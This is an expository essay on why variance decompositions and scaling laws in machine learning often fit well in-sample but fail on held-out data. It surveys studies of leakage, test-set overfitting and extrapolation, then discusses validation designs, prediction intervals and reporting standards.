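Nobody seems to have counted how often variance decompositions in machine learning fail on held-out data. A reliable count would require selecting published decompositions without regard to how they turned out, then testing each one on new data. The well-known cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because many of them became well known by failing. Three surveys come closest, but each counted something different.

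### Three surveys and their denominators

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a common way to forecast benchmark scores, which assumes that a model's score follows a straight line when plotted against some simple transformation of its loss on ordinary text. The paper found that scores closely followed such a line on 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

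Lourie and colleagues counted a task as a failure if its curve had the wrong shape. They did not fit each line to small models and measure its error on large ones, so 39% is not a rate of successful prediction. A line would fit many of the 28 failed tasks badly in-sample, and an analyst would notice. A sudden jump is more dangerous because it can follow a range where the line fitted well.

How a task is classified also depends on the experiment. A second study tested ten of the same tasks with different models and task formats. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study but closely followed a line in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

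*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fit a formula. A majority did not report validating their law in any meaningful way, although the survey's table suggests the majority was slim. The failure counted here is a lack of evidence, and an unvalidated law may still predict well.

In the survey, most of the papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50 to fit these laws. Only 28 of the 51 papers described how they fitted the curve, and the fitting method can change the result. When Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, starting the optimizer from the published coefficients gave nearly the published law, but searching over thousands of starting points gave a different law that fitted better.

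The largest count of papers with errors comes from outside machine learning research. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields that use machine learning for prediction, and the reviews identified 329 such papers in total. Every field had cases of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during fitting.

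The eleven reviews that state how many papers they examined found errors in 297 of 487 papers, or 61%. The share ranged from 11 of 58 papers in software engineering to all 62 in radiology. The 61% is probably too high for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan included only reviews that had found problems.

Leakage is also a different failure from fitting well in-sample and failing on held-out data. It invalidates the held-out test, whether the model is good or bad, so a reported held-out success can be false. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced studies that predict civil wars and found that every paper claiming a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression had leakage that no one could have found by reading the paper.

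### Choosing models on the test set

Other evidence suggests that held-out tests remain reliable despite a good deal of misuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Throughout each competition, competitors could see their scores on a public part of the test set and adjust their models to it. Scores on a private part, which Kaggle withheld until the end, determined the winner.

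Public and private scores agreed closely in most competitions. Even among the top submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had explanations other than overfitting. In one competition on brain recordings, the test data were split by person instead of at random, and another competition had only 400 public and 100 private test cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set.

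Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately chose hyperparameters by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 repeats and 30 random configurations per repeat. Choosing on the test set raised the scores of all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, which was nearly guaranteed because the procedure picks the highest test score available. But the increase was often small compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of the architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned this way.

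A rough calculation shows why the damage is limited. Suppose 30 models all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 1,000 test images, chance moves each score by about 0.95 points, and the best of 30 independent scores will be about 1.9 points too high. With 10,000 images, the excess is only 0.6 points. With 1,000 models instead of 30, the excess is 3.1 points on 1,000 images and 1.0 on 10,000. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are not independent and the excess is smaller still.

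Selection does more harm when validation data are scarce. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs. They looked for runs in which the final choice, the configuration with the best validation score, did worse on test data than an earlier choice. A run that cut test error from 20% to 15% but ended on a configuration with 17% would lose two of the five percentage points it had gained, a relative loss of 0.4.

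About 60% of the runs lost nothing. In about 10%, the relative loss exceeded 1, so the final choice was worse than the configuration the run started with. One collection had almost no losses, while two had losses in more than half of their runs. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved test performance by at least 0.001. In some of those runs, tuning could only have made test performance worse, so the rate of severe losses among all runs may differ.

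These three studies measured how well predictors maintain their scores, mostly on new cases from the same source. None of them tested a variance decomposition, and they provide little evidence about whether a predictor's parts mean anything.

### Two scaling laws that held up

Some decompositions have passed demanding tests. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small runs and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

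The formula clearly captured how the loss falls. Its printed predictions have an R² of about 0.92 when compared with always guessing the average of the five losses, which nobody could have known in advance. An error below 1% is weaker evidence, because the losses only range from 0.758 to 0.786 and guessing their average would have missed by about 0.9%.

The same fit barely constrains the separate terms. The floor could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2, which is a quarter of the largest model's loss, with almost no change in fit, so Uslu and colleagues report only an upper limit for it. The exponent for model size is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.29.

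Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fitted a law to search models, which turn queries and documents into vectors and match them. They trained five sizes of model on seven amounts of data, for 35 combinations, and recorded the lowest loss that each reached. Their formula is

L = A/(N^α × U^β) + δ,

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and U is the number of unique training examples. Multiplying the two factors means that a larger model cuts the loss by the same percentage at every amount of data when δ is zero, as it was in their fit. The in-sample R² was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for a formula of the Chinchilla type.

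| Runs held out | Number predicted | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model size in turn | 35 | 3.28% | 9.95% |
| Each amount of data in turn | 35 | 2.77% | 9.36% |
| Two largest sizes with the two largest amounts of data | 4 | 4.45% | 5.67% |
| Everything outside the 15 smallest combinations | 20 | 3.14% | 7.05% |

The last two tests both used a fit to the 15 smallest combinations. Losses in this study range from 0.375 to 1.936, so an average error of 3% is a good result. The evidence that this formula is better than the alternatives is weaker. Fu and Zhan chose it after comparing three formulas on all 35 combinations, and they ran the held-out tests only on the one they chose. They also checked the law's implication that larger models are preferable. The larger model reached a lower loss with similar compute, but both runs in that check came from the same 35 combinations.

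### Eight cases side by side

The table contrasts these successes with eight cases from interpretability, scaling laws, generalization studies and evaluation. Where a case had no ordinary in-sample result, the second column gives the easiest test the account passed.

| What was decomposed | In-sample or easiest result | Harder test | Outcome | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on TinyStories, into three sources of excess loss | Error of about 8%, lowest of six formulas | Most expensive runs | Error of about 20%, fourth of six | Probably misspecification |
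| Loss of two architectures, into a floor and a term that shrinks with scale | Good fits with shared or separate floors | Larger networks | Both versions predicted well but disagreed about which architecture wins at scale | Non-identifiability |
| Generalization gaps, by a single measure | Average rank correlation of 0.52 for scaled sharpness | Worst case over changes in training | All 24 measures failed somewhere | Misspecification |
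| Attention in bracket networks, into four directions | Nearly 100% agreement with the network | New bracket patterns | Considerable disagreement | Misspecification |
| Artificial activations, into sparse features | About 67% of variance explained | Comparison with the true features | Three of four designs found almost none | Non-identifiability |
| A random network's handling of names, into steps of an algorithm | Near-perfect accuracy with familiar names | New names | Failed, while a trained network passed | Too many free parameters |
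| Benchmark scores, into three factors | About 97% of variance explained | Models released later | Accurate on four tasks | None |
| Agents' success, into model, task and scaffold | 41% of explained variance credited to reasoning ability | None with a new model or task | Unknown | Unknown |

Bryant and Liu's formula lost only two of 18 tests, and the first row shows one of them. Some of the causes are debatable. In the bracket networks, for example, the narrow sample of sentences probably contributed to the failure, as well as the limit of four directions.

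Only one row has too many free parameters as its main cause, although that is the textbook explanation for a good fit that fails on held-out data. These failures are not a random sample, so they can't show how common that cause is in general. Still, comparing the number of parameters with the number of observations would have missed most of them.

### Telling the causes apart

An analyst can often identify the cause of a failure by comparing the in-sample error with the errors on a random split and on a harder test, then checking how much each term changes between refits.

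A decomposition with too many free parameters does much worse than its in-sample fit even on a random split, and the gap is roughly what the parameter count predicts. In the regression with 40 models and ten columns of noise, R² fell from an expected 0.26 in-sample to −0.36 on the random split. On TinyStories, the parameter count predicted almost no gap, and the random split showed none.

Choosing a measure after seeing the data produces the same kind of gap, and counting fitted parameters doesn't account for it. One measure in the generalization competition had no fitted weights, but its score fell from 32.6 to 0.37 on tasks where the team could not see the answers. If the test data also influenced the choice, the gap shrinks or disappears, and the problem can't be detected from the scores.

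In a distribution shift, performance holds up on a random split but drops on data of another kind, as when the "living room" latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French. The shift can be subtle. Fregonara and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

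A severely misspecified formula fits poorly even in-sample. The Farseer formula, for example, missed the MNIST runs by a factor of 2.2. Milder misspecification leaves a pattern in the errors, such as the Chinchilla formula's larger errors toward the corners of the Farseer grid.

Misspecification and distribution shift often cause failures together, because a slightly wrong formula does little harm until the data distribution changes. Refitting the same formula to the old and new data together helps distinguish the two causes. If one set of parameters fits both datasets well, the old data covered too narrow a range to determine those parameters. If no set does, the formula is wrong for the combined range.

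Every prediction error can be low even when a decomposition's terms are not identifiable. In that case, the estimated terms change between refits or when the analyst adds a plausible parameter. Examples include the floor and size exponent in the jet study, and the floor in the Chinchilla formula, which fell from 1.75 to 1.14 when Videau and colleagues added one exponent.

### What more data can fix

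Suppose a regression has 11 free parameters and the noise has a variance of 1. The equation also has the wrong shape, so even its best version has an average squared error of 0.5 against the true curve. The table gives the expected squared errors as the number of cases grows, with new outcomes observed at the same input values.

| Cases | In-sample error | Error on new outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
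| 40 | 1.225 | 1.775 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 1.473 | 1.528 | 0.055 |
| 4,000 | 1.497 | 1.503 | 0.0055 |

More data removes the error that comes from fitting noise, so the gap between in-sample and held-out error closes. But held-out error settles at 1.5, whereas an equation of the right form would reach 1. An analyst who watched only the gap would conclude that the problem was solved. More data also shrinks the uncertainty about each weight, so the wrong equation looks more precise.

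More test data can partly correct for selection. In the example of 30 equally good models, ten times as many test images cut the excess by about two thirds. But this works only if the analyst doesn't respond to the extra data by trying far more candidates, and data that already guided the choice can't correct the excess.

When the distribution shifts, the kind of data matters more than the amount. More English text would only confirm how well the "living room" latent detects the English phrase.

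More data of the same kind may not help with non-identifiability. For example, if every training run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, adding runs may never separate the size term from the data term. When the terms are merely hard to separate, extra runs do help, but the most informative ones tend to need a lot of compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, in their small-scale experiments, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. A team could use that compute on small networks and learn the loss near 4 million parameters very precisely, yet still have a poor estimate of the floor.

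## Choosing a held-out test and reporting the result

More data of the same kind prevents only some of these failures, so a team must also choose which data to hold out. The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable test | What the team withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The decomposition holds for other cases from the same population | Random split | Cases drawn at random |
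| It holds for new models, tasks or developers | Grouped split | Every case from some of the models, tasks or developers |
| It holds at a larger scale | Extrapolation test | The largest or most expensive runs |
| It will hold for future systems | Split by time | Everything released after a cutoff date |
| Its parts correspond to causes or mechanisms | Intervention | The effects of changes that the team makes to the system |

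A good result on a random split is weak evidence for any claim except the first. On the TinyStories runs, for example, the random split did not reveal the errors on the runs that used the most compute.

In a grouped split, the withheld groups have to match what the claim is about. Withholding only models gives little evidence about new benchmarks, so a claim about new models on new benchmarks requires withholding both. If a team withholds ten models and five benchmarks from a table of 60 models and 20 benchmarks, only the 50 scores that combine a withheld model with a withheld benchmark test the claim. The team can fit to 750 of the remaining scores but has to set aside the other 400, which involve a withheld model or a withheld benchmark but not both.

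A report that tests extrapolation should give the ratio of the held-out runs' compute to that of the fitted runs, because a test at three times the compute is poor evidence about runs at a thousand times. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can cover and stay accurate, and only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends judging a scaling law at the scale where people will use it to make decisions, and checking the errors for patterns, which can reveal a change of regime or an effect of the data mixture that the formula leaves out.

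A split by time is a different test from extrapolation, because a newer model may have a new architecture or training method without being any larger. Hindsight can also weaken a split by time. A team working in late 2026 that sets its cutoff at the end of 2025 already knows roughly how the 2026 models performed, and that knowledge can influence which factors it considers. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by publishing their formulas before the test models existed.

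None of these splits can establish a mechanism. A power law summarizes how loss behaves over some range, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that it doesn't identify the mechanism by itself. To support a claim about mechanism, a team should predict the effect of a change, such as removing a component or retraining on different data, and then make the change to test the prediction. Some interventions should be held out too, because a flexible explanation can fit the ones it was built on.

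### Nested validation

A team that uses held-out data to choose among decompositions needs other held-out data to test the winner. Nested validation provides both with one loop inside another:

1. Withhold one group of cases.
2. Using only the remaining groups, withhold each of them in turn and compare the candidate decompositions.
3. Refit the best candidate to all the remaining groups.
4. Predict the group withheld in the first step.
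5. Repeat with every other group, then pool the errors.

The procedure may select different factors in different rounds, so the pooled error describes the whole procedure rather than any single equation. A report should therefore mention how often the procedure selected each factor. If the selection changes from round to round, the factors' shares of variance are probably unstable too.

Every choice that depends on the outcome has to be made inside the cross-validation loop, without the withheld models. Suppose a team has 60 models and 40 candidate factors that are all random noise. The factor that correlates best with accuracy across all 60 models will have an in-sample R² of about 0.10. If the team then cross-validates a regression on that one factor, the held-out R² will still be about 0.07, because the team used the withheld models to pick the factor. On new models, the expected R² is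 about −0.10. Repeating the selection within each round would have revealed this.

Other choices leak information about the test set in less obvious ways. A team may compute principal components on the full table, fill in missing scores with averages that include the test models, or drop outliers after seeing which ones fit badly. Near-copies of a test model in the training data have a similar effect, even though no step of the analysis looks wrong.

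In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,800 training runs to fit formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. To test the formulas, they withheld all the runs at one of four levels of sparsity (the share of experts in use) or at one of six model sizes. Each time, they located the best settings again using only the remaining runs, then refitted every coefficient. When they withheld a sparsity level, their preferred formula typically missed the best learning rate by a factor of 1.11, compared with 1.28 for a formula that ignores sparsity.

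They had used these splits to choose the formula, so they needed another test. They fixed their predictions for a 12-billion-parameter model before looking at its losses. The model was sparser than any in the fit and was trained with more data and compute.

Tian and colleagues also compared their formula with two older ones. With the published coefficients, the settings from the older formulas gave losses 0.72% and 0.90% higher than those from the new one. When the team refitted the older formulas to the same runs, the gaps shrank to 0.14% and 0.10%. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from using coefficients that other researchers had estimated under different conditions. The remaining gaps are about as large as the 0.1% margin within which the team treats settings as near-optimal. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one such target and could not repeat the full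 set of runs with other random seeds.

### A design for 60 models from 12 families

Suppose a team has benchmark scores for 60 language models, five from each of 12 families. It wants to claim that adding training details, such as the share of code in the data, to training compute improves predictions of scores for new families. Because the claim is about new families, the test should use a grouped split that holds out whole families.

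The families also limit how much information the data contain. If the errors for any two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 models estimate an average about as precisely as 20 unrelated models would, since 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20. A property that is the same for every model in a family has only 12 values, however many models the team adds to each family.

Before fitting anything, the team writes down the benchmark version, the rules for excluding models, how it will measure each variable, and five candidate equations, each containing compute and a different set of other variables. It also writes down the error measure, the baselines, and the result that would count as failure.

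Preregistration means publicly depositing this plan with a time stamp. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it for interpretability research. Preregistration makes later changes to the plan visible without forbidding them. It is less effective here than in a new experiment because the scores are already public and the team has probably seen many of them.

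The team uses nested validation because the result of a single test on three withheld families would depend heavily on which three were chosen. It withholds each of the 12 families in turn and, each time, chooses among the five equations by withholding each of the other 11. This takes 12 × 11 × 5 = 660 small regressions, plus 12 refits, which a laptop can run in seconds. The team then fits its chosen equation to all 60 models and publishes it. Families released later provide a split by time.

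One baseline predicts the average score of the training families. The other uses only compute, and the team refits it in every round. The second baseline matters more because the claim is that the other facts improve on predictions from compute alone.

For each family, the team subtracts the chosen equation's mean squared error from that of the compute-only equation, so a positive difference is an improvement. The 95% interval for the average improvement is the mean of the 12 differences plus or minus 2.20 standard errors, where 2.20 is the multiplier for 12 values. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow because the rounds share most of their training data.

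The claim passes only if the whole interval is above zero. It fails if the average difference is zero or negative. If the average is positive but the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose these are the typical errors, in points of accuracy:

| Equation | In-sample | Random split | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Compute only | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
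| Compute and other facts | 4.5 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

The full equation's R² is 0.80 in-sample but 0.43 on new families, where compute alone reaches 0.54. The mean squared error on the new families is 49 for compute alone and 61 for the full equation, an average difference of −12, so the claim fails. If the 12 differences have a standard deviation of 20, the interval runs from about −25 to 1.

By the same calculation, the observed improvement with 12 families and that standard deviation would have had to exceed 12.7 for the claim to pass, which means reducing the typical error from 7.0 points to about 6.0. A team that expects a smaller improvement needs more families, and should do this calculation before it starts.

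### Intervals for extrapolated predictions

A prediction for a much larger training run also needs an interval, and Bryant and Liu explain why a bootstrap interval is too narrow. To compute one, the analyst refits the formula to many resampled versions of the data and reports the spread of the predictions. This spread measures how much the fitted curve moves between samples but leaves out how far a new observation may fall from the curve. It also shrinks as the data grow, even if the formula has the wrong shape and consistently misses in the same direction.

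For example, suppose a formula with five free parameters has the right shape, and the losses of 400 runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2%. Within the range of the data, the standard error of the fitted curve is about 2% × √(5/400), or 0.22%. A 95% bootstrap interval for the curve would extend about 0.44% on either side, and only about 17% of new losses would fall inside it. A 95% interval for a new loss should extend about 4% on either side.

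Bryant and Liu instead use conformal prediction, which bases the interval on errors that the formula has already made on data it had not seen. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new error is as likely as any of the earlier ones to occupy a given place in their ranking. Errors from a random split would not be a fair guide to extrapolation, so Bryant and Liu collect errors from a series of smaller extrapolations:

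1. Sort the runs along the axis of interest, such as compute.
2. Cut the list at 40% and fit the formula to the runs below the cut.
3. Divide the runs above the cut into slices of 10% and predict the loss of every run in every slice.
4. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss.
5. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.
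6. Sort all the errors and find the two values that leave 5% of them outside at each end.
7. Fit the formula to all the runs, predict the new loss, and use those two values to set the limits of a 90% interval.

With 100 runs, the ten cuts produce up to 375 errors, and the limits are the 18th lowest and 18th highest. Suppose these are −0.02 and 0.06, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for the new run. The interval then runs from 1.88 (2.00 × e^−0.06) to 2.04 (2.00 × e^0.02). It extends further below the prediction than above it because the formula's large errors were mostly overestimates.

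This is a clear improvement on the bootstrap because it includes both noise and any consistent error in the earlier extrapolations. It also gives wider intervals on harder data. For every formula, the intervals were wider on the TinyStories runs than on the Chinchilla runs.

The interval is not guaranteed to reach its 90% target. In the example, the 375 errors come from only 60 different runs, and the 15 most expensive runs appear in all ten rounds. If the new run lies much further from the data than any of the practice extrapolations reached, the interval will probably be too narrow. The early rounds may make it too wide, because they fit the formula to fewer than half of the runs and may make larger errors than the final fit would. A team can check the procedure by setting aside its most expensive runs entirely and counting how many of their losses fall inside the intervals.

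### One evaluation set is not enough

A scaling law can predict larger runs accurately on one set of tasks and still be a poor guide to others. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) measured how many evaluation data sets a team needs to avoid this. Tabular foundation models learn from synthetic tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. The researchers varied the models' size, training and synthetic data across more than 6,000 training runs, then fitted a curve to the best performance at each compute budget.

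The configuration that scores best at each budget on a few evaluation data sets may simply suit those data sets. To measure how much this matters, the researchers withheld one real-world data set and randomly chose between 1 and 20 of the others. They found the best configurations on the chosen data sets, scored the same configurations on the withheld one, and repeated this with other choices. They considered the gap between the two scores negligible once it fell below the scaling law's average in-sample error.

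The gap in negative log-likelihood, the kind of loss language models use, became negligible with eight data sets. The gap in AUROC became negligible only with 20, the largest number tried. A low fitting error therefore didn't show that the recommended configurations would work as well elsewhere.

The numbers 8 and 20 are not general recommendations, because the threshold is the formula's own fitting error, and a formula that fits badly would appear to need fewer data sets. The method is more useful, since any team with several evaluation sets can repeat it. Hog and colleagues also found that the synthetic evaluation data favored larger models, while the real data favored more training data, so a team using only synthetic evaluations would have divided its compute differently.

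Testing on a different kind of data has a similar problem. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one out-of-distribution test set predicts success on another. They fine-tuned language models to judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. They trained each model on one data set and tested it on seven others throughout training.

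Scores on all the test sets tend to rise as a model gets better at its training task, so they would correlate for that reason alone. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each test score from performance on the original data set and correlated the residuals. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between the SciTail and RTE test sets was 0.75 for OPT 13B, but it changed sign between two sizes of OLMo2, from −0.93 at 7B to 0.61 at 32B.

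Some of these reversals may be noise, because the correlations come from three short training runs per model, with at most 128 training examples, and many of the accuracies were close to chance. The raw accuracies are easier to interpret. After training on SNLI, another of the data sets, one OPT 30B model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. A researcher who had tested the model on only one of these would have been wrong about the other.

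Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalization need several test sets. A decomposition tested under only one distribution shift likewise needs more test sets. Researchers should report the result for each test set separately, because an average of 86.0% and 49.7% would hide the difference between them.

### When data are scarce

Cross-validation is useful when a study has only a few dozen cases, because it uses every case for both fitting and testing. For a least-squares equation with five free parameters, fitting to 55 cases instead of 60 raises the expected error on new cases by less than 1%. Fitting to only 30 would raise it by about 8%.

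Having few test cases is the more serious problem. If a team estimates a typical error from four independent cases with normally distributed errors, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 40 cases, it runs from 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate. Bryant and Liu warn against drawing conclusions from narrow margins on the small Gadre grid. Their conformal intervals would not solve this problem, because the errors for that grid would come from at most 21 different runs.

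Three model families are too few for any split to show much about families in general. The team could describe the models it has, report a corrected estimate such as Darlington's for new cases of the same kind, and wait for new families to appear. This is less satisfying than a test, but a test on one or two families could mislead readers into thinking the question is settled.

### Should exploratory work have to predict?

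Some researchers object that a decomposition is often a first look at the data, meant to suggest ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts exploratory work from its framework. That seems right, since nobody can preregister a pattern they have not yet noticed. But "these factors explain 80% of the variance" sounds like a general finding, so an exploratory paper should say that the figure is in-sample and how many alternatives the team tried. The exemption should also end when someone relies on the result. A developer who spends money on more code data because code explained a large share of the variance is predicting that the extra data will help.

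Another objection is that explaining differs from predicting. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) note that much of *REFORMS*, their checklist for science that relies on machine learning, does not apply to explanatory modeling with traditional statistics. The distinction matters because including a real cause in an equation can make its predictions worse. Suppose a factor contributes 0.01 to the variance of an outcome whose noise has a variance of 1. Estimating the factor's weight from 60 cases adds about 1/60, or 0.017, to the expected squared error, so an equation without the factor predicts better. With 400 cases, the added error falls to 0.0025 and including the factor helps.

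A factor may therefore have an effect even if it fails to improve held-out predictions, but explanatory claims still need to be tested. If a team believes that more code in the training data raises reasoning scores, it can train two small models that differ only in the share of code in their training data. This tests the claim more directly than a held-out R² would.

### Four sets of reporting standards

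Several groups have published standards that cover parts of this problem. All are voluntary except the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires with every submission.

| Standard | Intended for | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Scientific claims that rest on a model's performance | The population, why the data represent it, exclusions, how the data were split, leakage, uncertainty and limits |
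| *(Mis)Fitting* | Scaling laws | The formula and its variables, the models trained, how losses were collected, the fitting method with its starting values, and validation of the law |
| NeurIPS checklist | All submitted papers | How far results should generalize, data splits, how settings were chosen, what error bars cover, and compute |
| *Dead Salmons* | Interpretability | The questions an explanation should answer, its remaining error, rival explanations, uncertainty, null models and the type of claim |

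REFORMS is the most useful of the four for matching a test to a claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which begin with the population that the claim is about. A later item requires authors to justify why their data represent that population. A team that fitted 60 public models would have to say whether its claim covers those models, public models in general, or all language models, and the answer largely determines which split it needs.

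The *(Mis)Fitting* checklist covers fitting in much more detail than validation. It includes how a team counts parameters and compute, which 15 of the 51 surveyed papers did not explain. Validation is only one of many headings in the short version, so a team would need to decide for itself which validation suits its claim.

The NeurIPS checklist is mainly about disclosure. Authors can truthfully report a data split that doesn't suit their claim, and answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. Under two particularly relevant items, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones. The compute disclosure can reveal that a team tried many alternatives, but a total doesn't show what they were.

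Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the growth of the checklist's statistical requirements. In 2021 the checklist had a single question about error bars, such as those from rerunning an experiment with different random seeds, and Recht considers that question reasonable. By 2023 it also covered statistical significance, an expansion Recht calls "statistics creep." The criticism has some force for variance decompositions, because error bars from 30 random seeds can be very narrow and still give no information about a new model family. A clear statement of what varied is therefore more helpful than a longer list of statistics.

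*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses separate terms most directly, because it recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well. This standard would have helped with the uncertain floor of the scaling laws. The paper notes that estimating uncertainty need not take much computation, since researchers can resample stored activations. It also warns that restricting the set of questions cannot make an explanation unique, because removing questions does not rule out any explanations.

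### Reporting a failed test

For a variance decomposition, these standards and the cases above suggest a short list of items to report:

- the population that the claim covers and the held-out test chosen for it
- what the team withheld, and which choices it fixed before seeing the results
- every factor, formula and measure it tried, including those it discarded
- in-sample and held-out errors in their original units, with the baseline behind any R²
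- the error of a simple alternative refitted to the same data
- an interval, and the source of variation that it covers
- for an extrapolation, the distance between the fitted data and the test data
- how much each factor's share changes between refits and between plausible formulas

The hypothetical team with 60 models could report its failure like this:

> Our equation explained 80% of the variance in accuracy among the 60 models used to fit it, with a typical error of 4.5 points, but it failed our preregistered test on new families. We withheld each of the 12 families in turn and chose the equation again without it. The typical error rose to 7.8 points, compared with 7.0 for an equation that used only training compute. Mean squared error was 12 higher than with the compute-only equation (95% interval −1 to 25, based on variation between families). On random splits, the typical error was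 5.1 points, so our equation may still be useful for new models from these families. Two families with unusually high shares of code produced most of the additional error, but we noticed this after the test and have not checked it on other data. The appendix gives results for all five equations we considered. We do not claim that these factors improve predictions for new families, and their shares of variance describe only the 60 models studied here.

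The paragraph reports the failure in its first sentence and compares the equation with the baseline that beat it. It also separates the explanation the team found afterward from the test it had planned. The abstract should mention the failure too, because many readers will see only the 80%.

According to the NeurIPS checklist, reviewers will be specifically instructed not to penalize honesty about limitations, which may reassure researchers who worry that such a paragraph will get their paper rejected. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines also include a category for papers whose main contribution is a negative result. The result must be surprising, matter to the field and rest on deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't work, but the paper need not offer a solution. The failure in this example probably wouldn't qualify by itself, but it might if the team showed that the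 same factors fail across many benchmarks and explained why.
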